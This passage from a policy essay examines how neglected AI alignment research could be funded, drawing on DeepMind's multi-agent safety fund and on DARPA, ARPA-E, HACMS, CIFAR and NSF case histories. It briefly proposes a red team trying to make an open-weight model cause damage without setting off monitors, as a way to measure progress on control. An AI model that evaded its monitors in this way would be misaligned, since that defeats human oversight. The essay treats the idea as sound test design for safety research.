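The 2024 count included no papers on multi-agent safety, but on June 11, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a joint fund of up to $10 million for research on the topic in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*. The partners are ARIA, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact. Google's charitable arm is also supporting the fund. DeepMind argues that millions of agents from different organizations will soon negotiate and trade with one another, while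 most safety evaluations test one model at a time. It says that "no single lab can solve" the problem.

The fund supports outside researchers in four areas. Some will build realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, and others will study how abilities and failures emerge in large groups of agents. The fund also covers stress tests of the systems agents use to establish identity and reputation, and methods for monitoring populations of agents once companies deploy them.

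The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* gives an economic reason. Most current systems are teams of agents with a single owner, who has a strong incentive to make them work together. When agents have different owners, the foundation expects market forces to solve only some of the problems they cause. This fits the theory's prediction that companies will underinvest where harm is hard to trace to any one of them.

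It is encouraging that a lab will pay for research that also benefits its competitors, but the fund is small and the grants are short. Projects can request up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million, and last one or two years. Ten grants of the largest size would exhaust the fund. DeepMind's announcement does not break the total down by partner, so it is unclear how much comes from the lab, charities or British taxpayers. The partners also had earlier ties. Delaney and colleagues noted in 2024 that senior figures from DeepMind and Anthropic sat on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board. Applications closed in August 2026, with decisions due that autumn, so there are no research results yet.

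The table below sorts areas by how much work the labs appear to do in each. "Disputed" means the evidence conflicts, or papers exist but there is reason to doubt they meet the need.

| Area | Coverage by labs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Well covered | 31 of 80 lab papers up to 2024; strong commercial reasons |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Well covered | 19 of 80 lab papers, most from Anthropic; reviewers doubt that detection is enough |
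| Robustness | Well covered | 10 of 80 lab papers, and probably more unpublished |
| Multi-agent safety | Thinly covered | No lab papers up to 2024 under Delaney and colleagues' rules; 19 and 45 papers in the two field-wide counts |
| Agent foundations and other safety by design | Thinly covered | 2 of 80 lab papers; some former advocates have moved on |
| Learning theory for alignment | Thinly covered, according to testimony | No category in the main counts; Irving and Resolution have an interest in the claim |
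| Safety evaluations | Disputed | 9 of 80 lab papers, but labs may design tests that are too easy |
| Debate and similar methods for overseeing stronger AI | Disputed | Counted with human feedback; Delaney and colleagues expect labs to prefer methods that pay off sooner |
| Model organisms | Disputed | 1 of 80 lab papers, but more work on Anthropic's alignment blog |
| Control | Disputed | No lab papers up to 2024; OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors |

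## Case histories: how ARPA agencies work, and neglected fields that public money kept or lost

Governments have often funded research that industry neglected, and economists and historians have studied the results of some of it. Much of this literature concerns the US defense research agency DARPA. The United States founded it as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to guard against further technological surprises. It added "Defense" to the name in 1972. By 2018 the agency was spending about $3 billion a year on outside research through roughly 100 program managers. Historians give it part of the credit for the internet, the personal computer and the laser.

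### How an ARPA agency runs a program

Azoulay and colleagues trace the ARPA model to its managers' authority over programs and projects, and to a flexible organization. The agency is flexible because its director reports directly to the head of the department, it can hire people outside civil service rules at better salaries, and its contracts can get millions of dollars to a researcher "practically overnight". DARPA also has no laboratories of its own, so it needs few layers of management.

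A typical program at ARPA-E, the energy department's ARPA agency, starts when the agency hires a manager from a university or company on a three-year contract. The agency may hire a geologist hoping for a geothermal program, but it doesn't assign the topic. The manager spends up to 18 months talking to researchers and companies, holding workshops, and looking for a bottleneck that a modest sum could clear. The manager then pitches a program to the agency's leaders, who accept it or ask for more exploration. The resulting call for proposals might offer $30 million, enough to give ten teams $3 million each.

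Calls for proposals often set a numerical target. For a 2010 program on storing electricity for the grid, ARPA-E would fund only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, low enough to transform the industry. Battery companies have since adopted that figure as a benchmark. Outside experts review the proposals, but the manager chooses among them and often wants several competing approaches in the same program. The teams report every quarter, and the manager can revise their milestones, give them more money or time, or end a failing project.

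Projects last about three years, so a manager who spends 18 months designing a program will usually leave before it ends. Getting the results to users is also difficult. ARPA-E has a team that helps researchers take their technology to market, but a National Academies committee concluded in 2017 that the agency should rethink it.

These arrangements fit poorly with Manso's theory that the threat of early termination deters people from trying anything new. Azoulay and colleagues answer that in an ARPA agency the manager does the exploring. Someone running ten projects can back ten long shots and expect most of them to fail, even if each team has little slack. This protects a portfolio of ideas better than it protects a researcher with one slow idea. DARPA's approach has changed over time. In the 1960s and 1990s it tended to pick good people and give them broad topics, while George Heilmeier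 (director from 1975 to 1977) and Tony Tether (2001 to 2008) relied on milestones and go/no-go reviews.

Azoulay and colleagues also suspect that the parts of the model work well only when used together. A manager who can pick controversial projects but cannot stop the bad ones may do worse than an ordinary review panel. They offer this as a hypothesis because nobody has tested it on research agencies.

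### Managers as connectors

Erica Fuchs, who worked on that study, had earlier looked at how DARPA managers spend their time. In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010), she followed the agency's microsystems office from 1992 to 2008 and argued that the office changed the direction of technology by changing who worked with whom. The managers rarely came up with the ideas themselves and instead heard them from other people.

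In *ARPA*, a set of lecture slides, Fuchs quotes one manager's story about silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. A start-up founder had shown the manager that the material could be made. Then a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, brought a graph with only two points, showing how a key electrical property changed with the share of germanium. "Two dots don't make a program," the manager replied, and asked for a third. It arrived by fax the next day, and the researcher got a small grant. The manager also called a scientist at IBM, who was already studying the same effect, and funded that work with about $2 million. Another manager made teams use a process compatible with standard chip manufacturing, so that the rest of the industry could use their results.

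DARPA managers also make researchers present their work to one another, and the resulting community can outlast the program. Fuchs thinks this helps explain why critics were wrong to declare DARPA dead under Tether. They had looked at the agency's culture and structure, and missed informal habits that its managers passed on. Much of this evidence comes from interviews with people who ran or joined the programs, and they have reason to remember the connections that succeeded. But Azoulay and colleagues cite some supporting data from a study of inventions at MIT, which found that researchers with DARPA money were more likely to form new collaborations than those with money from other agencies.

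Alignment could use connectors of this kind. A good program manager could, without founding a new institute, bring together the separate groups that study debate and learning theory, as Resolution hopes to do.

### Where the model fits

Azoulay and colleagues do not recommend the ARPA model for every field, because it needs a mission with measurable goals. They doubt it would suit the US government's BRAIN Initiative, which aims at "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain", because nobody can say how much of the brain scientists understand so far.

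The technology should also be young. As research effort accumulates, performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology nears its limits. An ARPA agency does best near the bottom of the curve, where a technology exists but few people have worked on it. It is a poor fit for basic science with no use in view, which is too early, and for improvements to an established product, which are too late.

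The remaining condition is an inefficient innovation system, in which obstacles keep good ideas from reaching users. New energy technologies often need a lot of capital and have to compete with established suppliers as soon as they go on sale. Secrecy rules may prevent a company that develops something for the military from selling it to anyone else.

### HACMS: from proofs to a helicopter

Formal verification was in roughly this position in 2012. For decades its advocates had promised software without the bugs that hackers exploit, but they could only verify programs too simple to be of much use. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide. Then two teams verified something practical. One produced seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 10,000 lines of code took two person-years to design and write. Proving that the code meets its specification took another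 11 person-years, and the proof ran to 480,000 lines. The other team produced CompCert, a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a processor, and proved that the translation does not change what the program does.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) calls these two results crucial to DARPA's decision to fund High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). NICTA, an Australian research center, produced the first, and INRIA, France's national institute for computing research, produced the second. Public institutions abroad had therefore done the slowest part of the work before DARPA built a program on it.

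Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist from Tufts University, presented the program to potential applicants in February 2012. The slides, DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012), call for experts on military vehicles, specialists in verifying operating systems and control systems, people to combine the pieces, and a "red team" of professional attackers. DARPA planned three 18-month phases and defined a successful attack in advance as one that ran the attackers' own code on the vehicle, made the sensors report false values, or kept users from completing their mission. The red team would test the vehicles at the start and again at the end of each phase. DARPA told applicants that the teams would not compete and that it did not expect to drop any of them, so the milestones worked more as feedback than as a threat.

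The program paired openly available vehicles with restricted ones. All the researchers had access to an open-source quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, but only Boeing's engineers had access to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. The researchers developed their tools on the drone, and Boeing's staff then applied them to the helicopter.

In the first test, the red team connected to the drone in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over. Boeing's engineers were confident that the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA's online case study *HACMS*, but the red team took control of that as well.

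Over the next 16 months, the researchers rewrote most of the drone's software. They proved, among other things, that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team then had six weeks and the full source code but could not break in.

Engineers can rarely replace all the software on a real aircraft, so the second phase was a harder test in which the attackers started with control of some of it. The researchers used seL4 to divide the drone's onboard computer in two, with the security-critical code on one side and ordinary camera software on the other, and gave the red team complete control of the camera side. The attackers destroyed the camera software but could not reach anything else, even with the drone in the air. The red team later attacked the helicopter in flight with two test pilots aboard, and failed again. In August 2021, DARPA took the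 drone to the hacker conference DEF CON, where it again withstood attack, as Gernot Heiser (2021) reported to fellow seL4 developers.

The joint project behind the drone and helicopter work was cheap by military standards. It cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

The result is strong but narrow. DARPA excluded attacks that required physical access and assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the proofs did not rule out radio jamming. Fisher and colleagues warn that a proof only applies if its assumptions hold. When other researchers tested compilers with random programs, they found errors even in CompCert, all in parts whose correctness had been assumed rather than proved. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards each managed HACMS at some point, so their enthusiasm is predictable, though the red team's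 repeated failures are hard to dismiss. Launchbury also founded Galois, which did much of the programming. Recruiting program managers from the field brings in expertise but creates conflicts of interest, which would be at least as common in alignment.

### What happened after the demonstration

HACMS ended in 2017, and military demand was slow to develop. Congress directed the Pentagon to study the program's methods. DARPA ran further programs on topics such as verifying old code and translating it into safer languages, and Fisher later returned to head the office responsible. In *Provable Security*, a Pentagon presentation from May, Shull (2026) counts over 20 cases in which DARPA's formal methods moved into military procurement programs. But the Pentagon was still drafting a strategy for using them widely, as a Senate committee had ordered. Shull identifies three obstacles to wider use: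 a shortage of experts, a belief that the methods cost too much, and the absence of any policy that rewards using them. DARPA's trials to measure the methods' costs and benefits run until 2028.

Richards gives an economic reason for the delay. A flaw in a system already in use can cost 300 to 1,000 times as much to fix as one that engineers catch at the start. But when verification prevents a flaw, nobody finds out what it would have cost, so the buyer never sees the saving. Richards concludes that the government itself has to create the conditions for adoption. Alignment research has the same problem, since nobody finds out what a disaster it prevented would have cost.

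Work on formal verification continued because DARPA followed one program with another and some of the same people stayed involved. On its own, the four-and-a-half-year HACMS program would have left a very secure drone and perhaps not much else. Companies adopted versions of the idea that took less effort, without a government program. Facebook, for example, built a tool that proves the absence of a few common bugs within ten minutes of a programmer's change, which is useful but much weaker than the proofs produced under HACMS.

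### Canada's bet on neural networks

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) kept a neglected field going for longer with far less money. CIFAR is a nonprofit that gets its core funding from the federal government, provincial governments and private donors. Fraser Mustard, a doctor, founded it in 1982 as a "university without walls". The Economist's *The founding of Maple Valley* (2017) credits Canada's success in AI to an openness to unorthodox ideas that turned limited resources into an advantage.

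Geoffrey Hinton became a CIFAR fellow in 1987, shortly after moving from the United States to Canada. According to Toronto Life, he moved partly because he disliked that the Defense Department funded most American AI research. He worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections, when most AI researchers preferred to write explicit rules. CIFAR and Canada's science research council both supported his work.

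In 2004, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. CIFAR gave it $2.5 million over five years (Hemmadi, 2024, *'Future leaders'*). That was $500,000 a year for researchers at several universities, which was too little to equip laboratories. The program mainly supported and connected people who already had jobs. Its first summer school, in 2005, brought 28 people to the University of Toronto. Professors taught in the morning, and students spent some afternoons testing models together. The researchers sometimes beat one another to a result, but they also helped one another stay in the field. Hugo Larochelle, a young professor, lent a successful federal grant application to Graham Taylor, who was applying for the same kind of grant.

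The program grew slowly. In 2014, after Hinton had led it for ten years, its summer school still had only about 40 people. CIFAR renewed the program in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* (also the program's current name). Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* reports that CIFAR funds programs for five years at a time and renews most of them at least once.

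The program's early members included Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for deep learning. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, presents this history as a vindication of CIFAR, which published the article. The effect of the money is harder to establish. Hinton once said that without CIFAR "I would never have moved here", which suggests that Canada gained a field it would otherwise have lost. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun might have persisted elsewhere, and neural networks might have succeeded around the same time anyway, once computers became fast enough.

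Having several sources of money probably helped. Ontario had agreed to give CIFAR $4 million a year for five years from 2018, but a new government stopped the funding after the first payment (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2019). CIFAR renewed the neural network program that same year.

Many of the summer school's early students later joined Google, Meta and OpenAI, because companies wanted neural networks as soon as they worked. In that sense, public money only had to last until companies started funding the field. If an alignment topic never becomes profitable, companies may never fund it, and the public funder would have to keep paying.

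### Lighthill and the American cuts

In the early 1970s, Britain's AI researchers, mainly at Edinburgh and Sussex, depended heavily on the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science. The council worried that AI was not delivering what its advocates had promised. Edinburgh also wanted an expensive American computer, the DEC-10, which most American AI researchers used. The council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician famous for work on fluids, to assess the field. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) reports that the council said it chose an outsider to get an unbiased view.

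In his 1973 report, Lighthill accepted that industrial automation and computer models of the brain had value, but he harshly criticized the work meant to connect them, including attempts to build general-purpose robots. British funding for AI shrank afterward, and the report has received much of the blame.

Lighthill was less neutral than the council described. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council steered his supposedly independent report early on. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. AI's most ambitious work was bound to look bad by that standard. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. A funder that wants to avoid asking alignment researchers to judge their friends'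 work could easily make the same mistake.

In the United States, the pressure came from Congress, which from 1969 required by law that military research have a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". In the 1960s, ARPA had funded AI generously, choosing talented people and leaving them alone. It then moved money from long-term research to military applications, and under Heilmeier it introduced what Fuchs's slides call "mid-term exams". AI laboratories that had relied on open-ended grants had to explain how their work would help the armed forces, and several lost funding.

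### Why Canada's program lasted

Neither the British nor the American decision was obviously foolish at the time. AI researchers had promised too much, and some of the projects that lost funding may have deserved to. But the Canadian program had several advantages that had little to do with the quality of its science.

CIFAR's program was cheap, so nobody had to justify it against spending on hospitals or missiles. By contrast, when Edinburgh requested a large computer, the research council had to make a decision about the whole field. Alignment researchers who need a lot of computing power should expect similar scrutiny. CIFAR had also promised five years of support before it would judge the results. It existed to support unusual collaborations and had no military or industrial mission that politicians could tighten. American AI relied so heavily on one department that the entire field could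 suffer when Congress changed what it expected of the military.

These comparisons are suggestive, but I would not build a funding policy on them alone.

Case histories can show that a way of funding research is possible and how it worked, but not how often it works, because people rarely write the history of a small program that met for twenty years and produced nothing. CIFAR has renewed its program on gravity and the extreme universe since 1986, so a program's long life at CIFAR doesn't show that its field is close to a major breakthrough. There is also no comparison group. To learn whether patience worked, a historian would need a list of all the unfashionable fields that funders backed in 2004, along with similar fields that they turned down.

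### Copies of DARPA

The agencies that copied DARPA partly make up for this, because some have less to show. By 2018, ARPA-E had been awarding money for about nine years without a success on the scale of the internet. Azoulay and colleagues caution that it may be too soon to judge, since a new kind of battery can take decades to affect the market. But they also describe handicaps that DARPA does not have. Clean energy is more politically vulnerable than defense, so ARPA-E adopted outside reviews that DARPA managers don't need. ARPA-E also has no customer like the armed forces to buy what its researchers invent.

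Congress created HSARPA in 2002 to do for homeland security what DARPA does for defense. It placed the agency inside the new department's science directorate, so HSARPA never had DARPA's direct access to department leadership, and it has not earned a comparable reputation. The Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program, also inspired by DARPA, shared the cost of risky research with companies. Critics called it corporate welfare, and Congress abolished it in 2007, in the same law that authorized ARPA-E. *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that opponents tend to attack unusual technology programs as attempts by senior bureaucrats to pick winners.

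These agencies differed from DARPA in too many ways for anyone to isolate the cause. Still, an agency modeled on DARPA can copy the job title "program manager" more easily than it can secure independence, a buyer and political protection.

### Would alignment suit an ARPA program?

Britain's ARIA is already running an ARPA-style program on AI safety, and the older cases suggest which parts of alignment are likely to suit that approach. Measurable milestones are easiest to imagine for control. A funder could take an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and study, and give a red team six weeks to make it do damage without setting off the monitors. The share of attacks that succeeded would be a clear measure of progress, but it would mean less than the helicopter test did. The proofs about seL4 cover every input, including those the attackers never thought of,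 while a monitor that stops this year's red team may fail to catch a more capable model next year.

Learning theory is harder to fit into an ARPA-style program. A program could set targets for predicting Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's misalignment gap, but somebody would first have to write down what people want from the model. Fisher and colleagues point out that a sentence or so is enough to say what a correct compiler does, but nobody can concisely say the same for an operating system kernel. A general-purpose assistant is much harder to specify than either.

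Agent foundations has no obvious measure of progress. If a manager demanded quarterly advances toward a definition of agency, researchers would probably produce them, but the results would probably be worthless. The field looks more like neural network research in 2004, and a small, renewable program like CIFAR's would suit it better.

Most of the neglected topics are young enough for the ARPA model. RLHF is not, since every major lab already uses it and works to improve it. Some theory may be too young, because there is no technology yet for a manager to develop. HACMS began only after seL4 and CompCert had shown that verification could work on useful software, and alignment theory has no comparable demonstration.

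The innovation system is inefficient because an outsider who finds a better way to train a frontier model cannot try it on one, and the labs may see no profit in doing so. HACMS got around a similar obstacle with its paired vehicles. An alignment program could likewise let everyone develop methods on open-weight models while a lab's own staff tried them on a frontier model, without handing over its weights. The main uncertainty is whether results would carry over. Boeing's helicopter ran different software from the drone, but engineers could inspect both and knew fairly well how they differed, whereas nobody understands a frontier model that well.

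It is less clear who the customer would be. The labs are the obvious users, but they have little reason to adopt a method that mainly protects other people. Governments could become customers by requiring evidence of alignment in the AI systems they buy. Shull's presentation describes a similar approach for military software, with levels of evidence that range from an automatically generated map of the system to proofs of security against specified threats. Contractors could begin at the lower levels, and a program would pay for the higher ones only where it needed them.

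Azoulay and colleagues argue that a clear mission matters more to DARPA than having the military as its only customer. They note that the armed forces now account for a small share of demand for computers and microprocessors, yet DARPA still finds ways to influence both. That is mildly encouraging for a government that buys only a small part of what the labs sell. But even the Pentagon, which controls what goes into its own aircraft, was still working out how to make verified software routine nine years after HACMS. An alignment program would have less control over its users, so it would need at least one lab to take on Boeing's role from the start.

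## Agency records and natural experiments: what program managers do with their discretion

An agency's own files cover the rejected proposals and failed projects that most histories leave out. ARPA-E let the researchers Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney study its files. The agency suits this kind of study because outside experts score every full proposal, but its managers can overrule them. DARPA does not use peer review, so nobody can compare its managers' choices with reviewers' scores.

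### How managers depart from the reviewers

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. On average, three reviewers scored each one from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants could reply to criticism. A program manager then recommended which proposals to fund, and the agency's director nearly always agreed. About 31 percent of the proposals were selected.

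Goldstein and Kearney measured how far managers departed from reviewers' scores by working out what each program would have funded on scores alone. For example, a program on batteries for electric cars received 74 proposals and chose nine. Scores alone would have selected the nine with the highest averages, so any funded project ranked below those was the manager's choice. Of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent had ranked too low to be funded on scores alone. The figure would have been around 69 percent if managers had ignored the scores completely, so the reviewers did have some influence. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of funding by about 19 percentage points, less than half the effect that strict ranking would have produced.

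Managers also favored proposals that divided the reviewers. If two proposals both averaged 3.5, managers were more likely to fund one with scores of 5, 3.5 and 2 than one with three scores of 3.5. A high top score improved a proposal's chances, while a low bottom score barely hurt them. When Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the evidence that managers favored disagreement itself weakened, but the evidence that they favored a high top score grew stronger.

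Several managers said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the comments. Proposals that reviewers called "creative" did better than others in the same program with the same average score. But only 2 percent of reviews used the word, and none of the other 14 words tested predicted anything beyond the score, so this result could be due to chance.

Variety is one good reason, unrelated to taste, for managers to depart from the reviewers' ranking. Managers see every proposal, while half the reviewers handled six or fewer. The battery program funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. If a program already has five strong electrode projects, a decent proposal for a different chemistry may add more than a sixth electrode project.

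Some managers used their discretion much more than others. The share of projects chosen against the rankings ranged from about 30 percent in one program to 91 percent in another, according to *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2017 assessment that draws on the same researchers' work.

### How the low-ranked projects turned out

Three quarters of the 165 finished projects had produced a paper, a patent application or some sign of commercial interest, such as private investment. The low-ranked projects did about as well as the rest. Goldstein and Kearney ran 15 comparisons and found two exceptions, both among projects that had received an especially low score from one reviewer. Those projects were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any output. Chance alone could produce one or two such results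 in 15 comparisons, though harsh critics may also notice problems that managers are too quick to dismiss.

The lack of clear harm from managers' choices is weaker evidence in their favor than it sounds. On patents, projects with low average scores are estimated to have done 3 points better than the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 20 points worse to 25 points better. No one knows how the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected would have done.

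The main argument for discretion is that it finds rare breakthroughs, which the study could not have detected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 projects chosen by reviewers transforms a field, compared with one in 200 chosen by managers. Even with that fivefold advantage, there would be a 44 percent chance that 165 projects chosen by managers included no breakthrough. The oldest projects had also started only six years before the study period ended.

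A second National Academies evaluation, released in August 2026, covered a longer record. Its press release, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), reports that companies with ARPA-E awards went on to get more patents and more investment than applicants the agency turned down. Grist, a climate news site, adds that about 40 percent of grants drew other companies into the same technology. But if managers are good at spotting promising companies, the ones they chose would have done better than the rejected applicants even without the money. An earlier study with a different comparison group had less favorable results. UMass Amherst, where Goldstein then worked, reported that ARPA-E's startups produced more patented inventions but were no better at raising venture capital, surviving, finding a buyer or going public.

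ARPA-E paid for the 2026 evaluation, and the National Academies disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advises an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, and the other oversees staff who have ARPA-E funding. The Academies said they could not find anyone with the first member's expertise who had no conflict.

### Changing projects midway

Managers keep their discretion after they award the money. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, treat this discretion as options to shrink, extend or abandon a project once the manager knows more about it. These options can be valuable. If ten projects each cost $1 million a year for three years, and it is obvious after the first year that six will fail, stopping those six saves $12 million, enough for four new projects.

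ARPA-E's managers adjust projects much more often than they stop them. They change timelines most and respond more to poor performance than to strong. The National Academies found that the average project gained $200,000 and half a year. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17 percent had such changes at least once a year on average. The true rates are probably higher, because staff did not always record a revised target or date as a change.

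These decisions follow quarterly reviews, in which the manager rates each project green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (possibly beyond recovery). Over the agency's first six years, 55 percent of the ratings were green and 7 percent red. ARPA-E still rates projects this way, and in slides for grant recipients it warns that its ratings will not always match a team's own assessment (ARPA-E, 2024).

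About a third of ARPA-E projects rated red had a better rating the next quarter, and some recovered after several red quarters in a row. By early 2014 the agency had terminated only 18 of 362 projects, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*. The 2017 assessment counted 25 early terminations, which is 6 percent of the 440 completed projects it gives in one place or 11 percent of the 234 it gives in another. Either way, an ARPA-E team faces a much milder threat than the researcher in Manso's theory who loses everything after one bad period. The low termination rate may also mean that some managers keep funding failing projects, or that the projects were less risky than advertised.

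Projects that managers cut short or trimmed were less likely to produce results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Managers may have correctly identified the weak projects, but a team that plans for three years and gets two may also have nothing finished to publish. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

About 70 percent of projects changed managers at least once, and the National Academies found no sign that this hurt them. Projects that changed managers were somewhat more likely to file for a patent. This is reassuring for any agency with fixed terms, including ARIA, whose AI safety program has also changed directors, but the finding may not hold for alignment theory. A new manager can take over a battery project using its cost target and test results, whereas the case for a line of theory may be understood mainly by the person who funded it.

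### Permission that staff hardly used

Staff who are given discretion may not use it. Between 1990 and 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its program officers award small exploratory grants without outside review. Wagner and Alexander (2013) studied the results in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*. Officers could spend up to 5 percent of their budgets on these grants but spent less than 1 percent. Some of the grants nonetheless led to work that experts considered transformative.

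The officers were probably cautious partly because the foundation normally runs on peer review, so an officer who bypassed it had to answer for the choice alone. ARPA-E's managers leave after a few years and cannot build a career there on safe decisions. The officers' caution also makes the grants' success harder to interpret, because they probably spent the little money they used on the ideas they felt surest about. The next 4 percent might have produced worse results.

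Agencies keep returning to the idea of fast grants. IFP, a science policy think tank, credits the foundation's fast grants with getting money to COVID-19 researchers sooner than the National Institutes of Health did. In December 2026, ARPA-E announced its own scheme, meant to speed up decisions on exploratory research outside its established programs (Patel, 2026, *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*).

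### Letting applicants choose the topic

Officials also use discretion before any proposal arrives, when they decide what to ask for. The US Air Force has long bought research from small companies by publishing narrow topics, each describing a technology it wants. In 2018 it also began running open topics, where companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Opening up Military Innovation*.

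Their method, a regression discontinuity design, addresses a weakness in the ARPA-E evaluation, where the winners may simply have been better companies. Air Force evaluators score the proposals in each competition, and those above a cutoff win contracts. If the cutoff is 70, a company that scores 71 is probably much like one that scores 69, but only the first gets a contract. If companies just above and just below the cutoff later diverge, the award is the most plausible cause.

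Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital, to patent, and to sell to the military outside the small-business program. Winning a conventional competition, with its narrow topic, had no detectable effect on any of these, but it did make the company more likely to win another small-business award, so the same contractors tended to return. Open competitions also attracted younger companies.

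The study is the best causal evidence here, but it bears on alignment only indirectly. It measures the effect of awards on companies near the cutoff, so it provides little evidence about the strongest applicants. Venture capital is also an odd measure of success for neglected research, since a topic that investors readily fund is probably not very neglected. The reform also gave freedom to applicants rather than to managers. Its most useful lesson may be about how to write a call for proposals. ARPA-E's grid storage program set a target cost but did not specify the chemistry, and an alignment manager could similarly specify a failure to prevent without prescribing the method.

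### Favoritism and honest mistakes

Managers who can overrule reviewers can also use that power to favor friends. When an ARPA-E manager has a conflict of interest, a different manager handles the proposal and runs the project if it is funded. The director's approval is a further check, but a director who almost always agrees will catch only flagrant cases. Reviewers' scores for a team's qualifications were weak predictors of which proposals managers chose, which is mild evidence against a bias toward famous names. But Goldstein and Kearney removed identifying details before they took the data away, and they did not test whether managers favored former colleagues.

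Honest mistakes are harder to guard against. A manager who believes in a dead end will find the one reviewer who agrees, and may fill a whole program with projects that repeat the mistake. The National Academies cite a study of hiring that gives reason to worry about discretion. People whom managers hired despite low scores on a job test left sooner than higher scorers did. The comparison is imperfect, because a hiring test is probably a better guide than three reviewers' opinions of an untried idea, but the managers in that study presumably trusted their own judgment, as program managers do.

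ARPA-E guards against managers' bad judgment mainly through argument among colleagues. Managers pitch their programs to one another and expect criticism, and several former managers said that the worst response was for nobody to challenge the pitch. Funding competing approaches limits the damage from a wrong guess, and fixed terms eventually remove a manager who keeps guessing wrong. These safeguards work better in an agency with a dozen managers than in one with a single person in charge of AI safety. A country that can afford only one such manager would benefit from keeping ordinary peer-reviewed grants as well, so that a good idea the manager dislikes has another possible source of funding.

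An alignment funder could copy ARPA-E's practice of collecting reviewer scores that do not bind program managers. If managers also recorded why they overruled reviewers, outsiders could later check whether those reasons held up.

These safeguards do not protect managers from their own government. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in 2018 that the Department of Energy had reviewed ARPA-E's awards against the new administration's priorities. The review delayed projects and made staffing difficult for teams the agency had already selected.

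### Who could manage an alignment program

An alignment program manager who followed ARPA-E's example would look for proposals with an enthusiastic reviewer, and would need to judge how far to trust that enthusiasm. ARPA-E's sample included 553 reviewers, but in a specialty as small as agent foundations, the enthusiast may have supervised the applicant or want to hire them. ARPA-E's managers sometimes discount a reviewer who is outside their expertise or who scores everyone harshly. To do the same, an alignment manager would need to know the field's friendships and feuds as well as its mathematics.

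The manager would also need to understand theory and how labs train models. A learning theorist can tell whether a proof is correct, but someone has to judge whether its assumptions are close to the conditions of a real training run. The manager should also know what labs have tried but not published, since the program could otherwise pay to repeat it. People who recently left a lab know the most about this, though their knowledge goes out of date quickly and confidentiality agreements may limit how they can use it.

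ARPA-E's record suggests that governments can hire people of this caliber. The National Academies looked at 32 of its managers, all with research doctorates. About a third had worked only in industry, somewhat fewer only in universities, and the rest in both. The agency found them mostly by word of mouth. Managers said they were drawn by the chance to work on new ideas, the motivation of a fixed term, and the ability to support about 20 projects at once, compared with two or three at even the largest company.

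An alignment program could match the first two attractions but probably not the third. An energy researcher who joined ARPA-E gained a budget at least ten times larger, while a researcher who leaves a frontier lab gives up computing power that no grant program can replace. Pay is another obstacle. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes US law, ARPA-E can pay up to Level II of the government's executive scale, a deputy cabinet secretary's salary, plus a limited supplement. That is generous for a civil servant, but a lab can easily pay more. Even ARPA-E now draws on a narrower group. Lowry reports that its hiring has shifted toward late-career people and those from national laboratories, and away from people who have worked only in industry.

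Where managers hope to work next can also affect what they fund. Of 16 who had left ARPA-E by the time of the 2017 assessment, five were working in industry and another four had mixed careers. The obvious industrial employer for an alignment manager is a frontier lab, and a manager who hopes to work at one may hesitate to fund research that embarrasses it. A ban on joining a lab for a year or two after leaving the agency would reduce this temptation but put off some of the best candidates.

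A public funder would need few such people, since one manager can run a sizable program. At least some of them will take a government job, as Irving did for about the length of an ARPA-E term.

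## Experiments and comparisons: how proposals are judged and how failure is treated

ARPA-E's files cannot show how the same researchers would have done under different funding terms. Evidence from biomedicine comes closer to answering that question, because two large American funders support similar scientists under very different rules.

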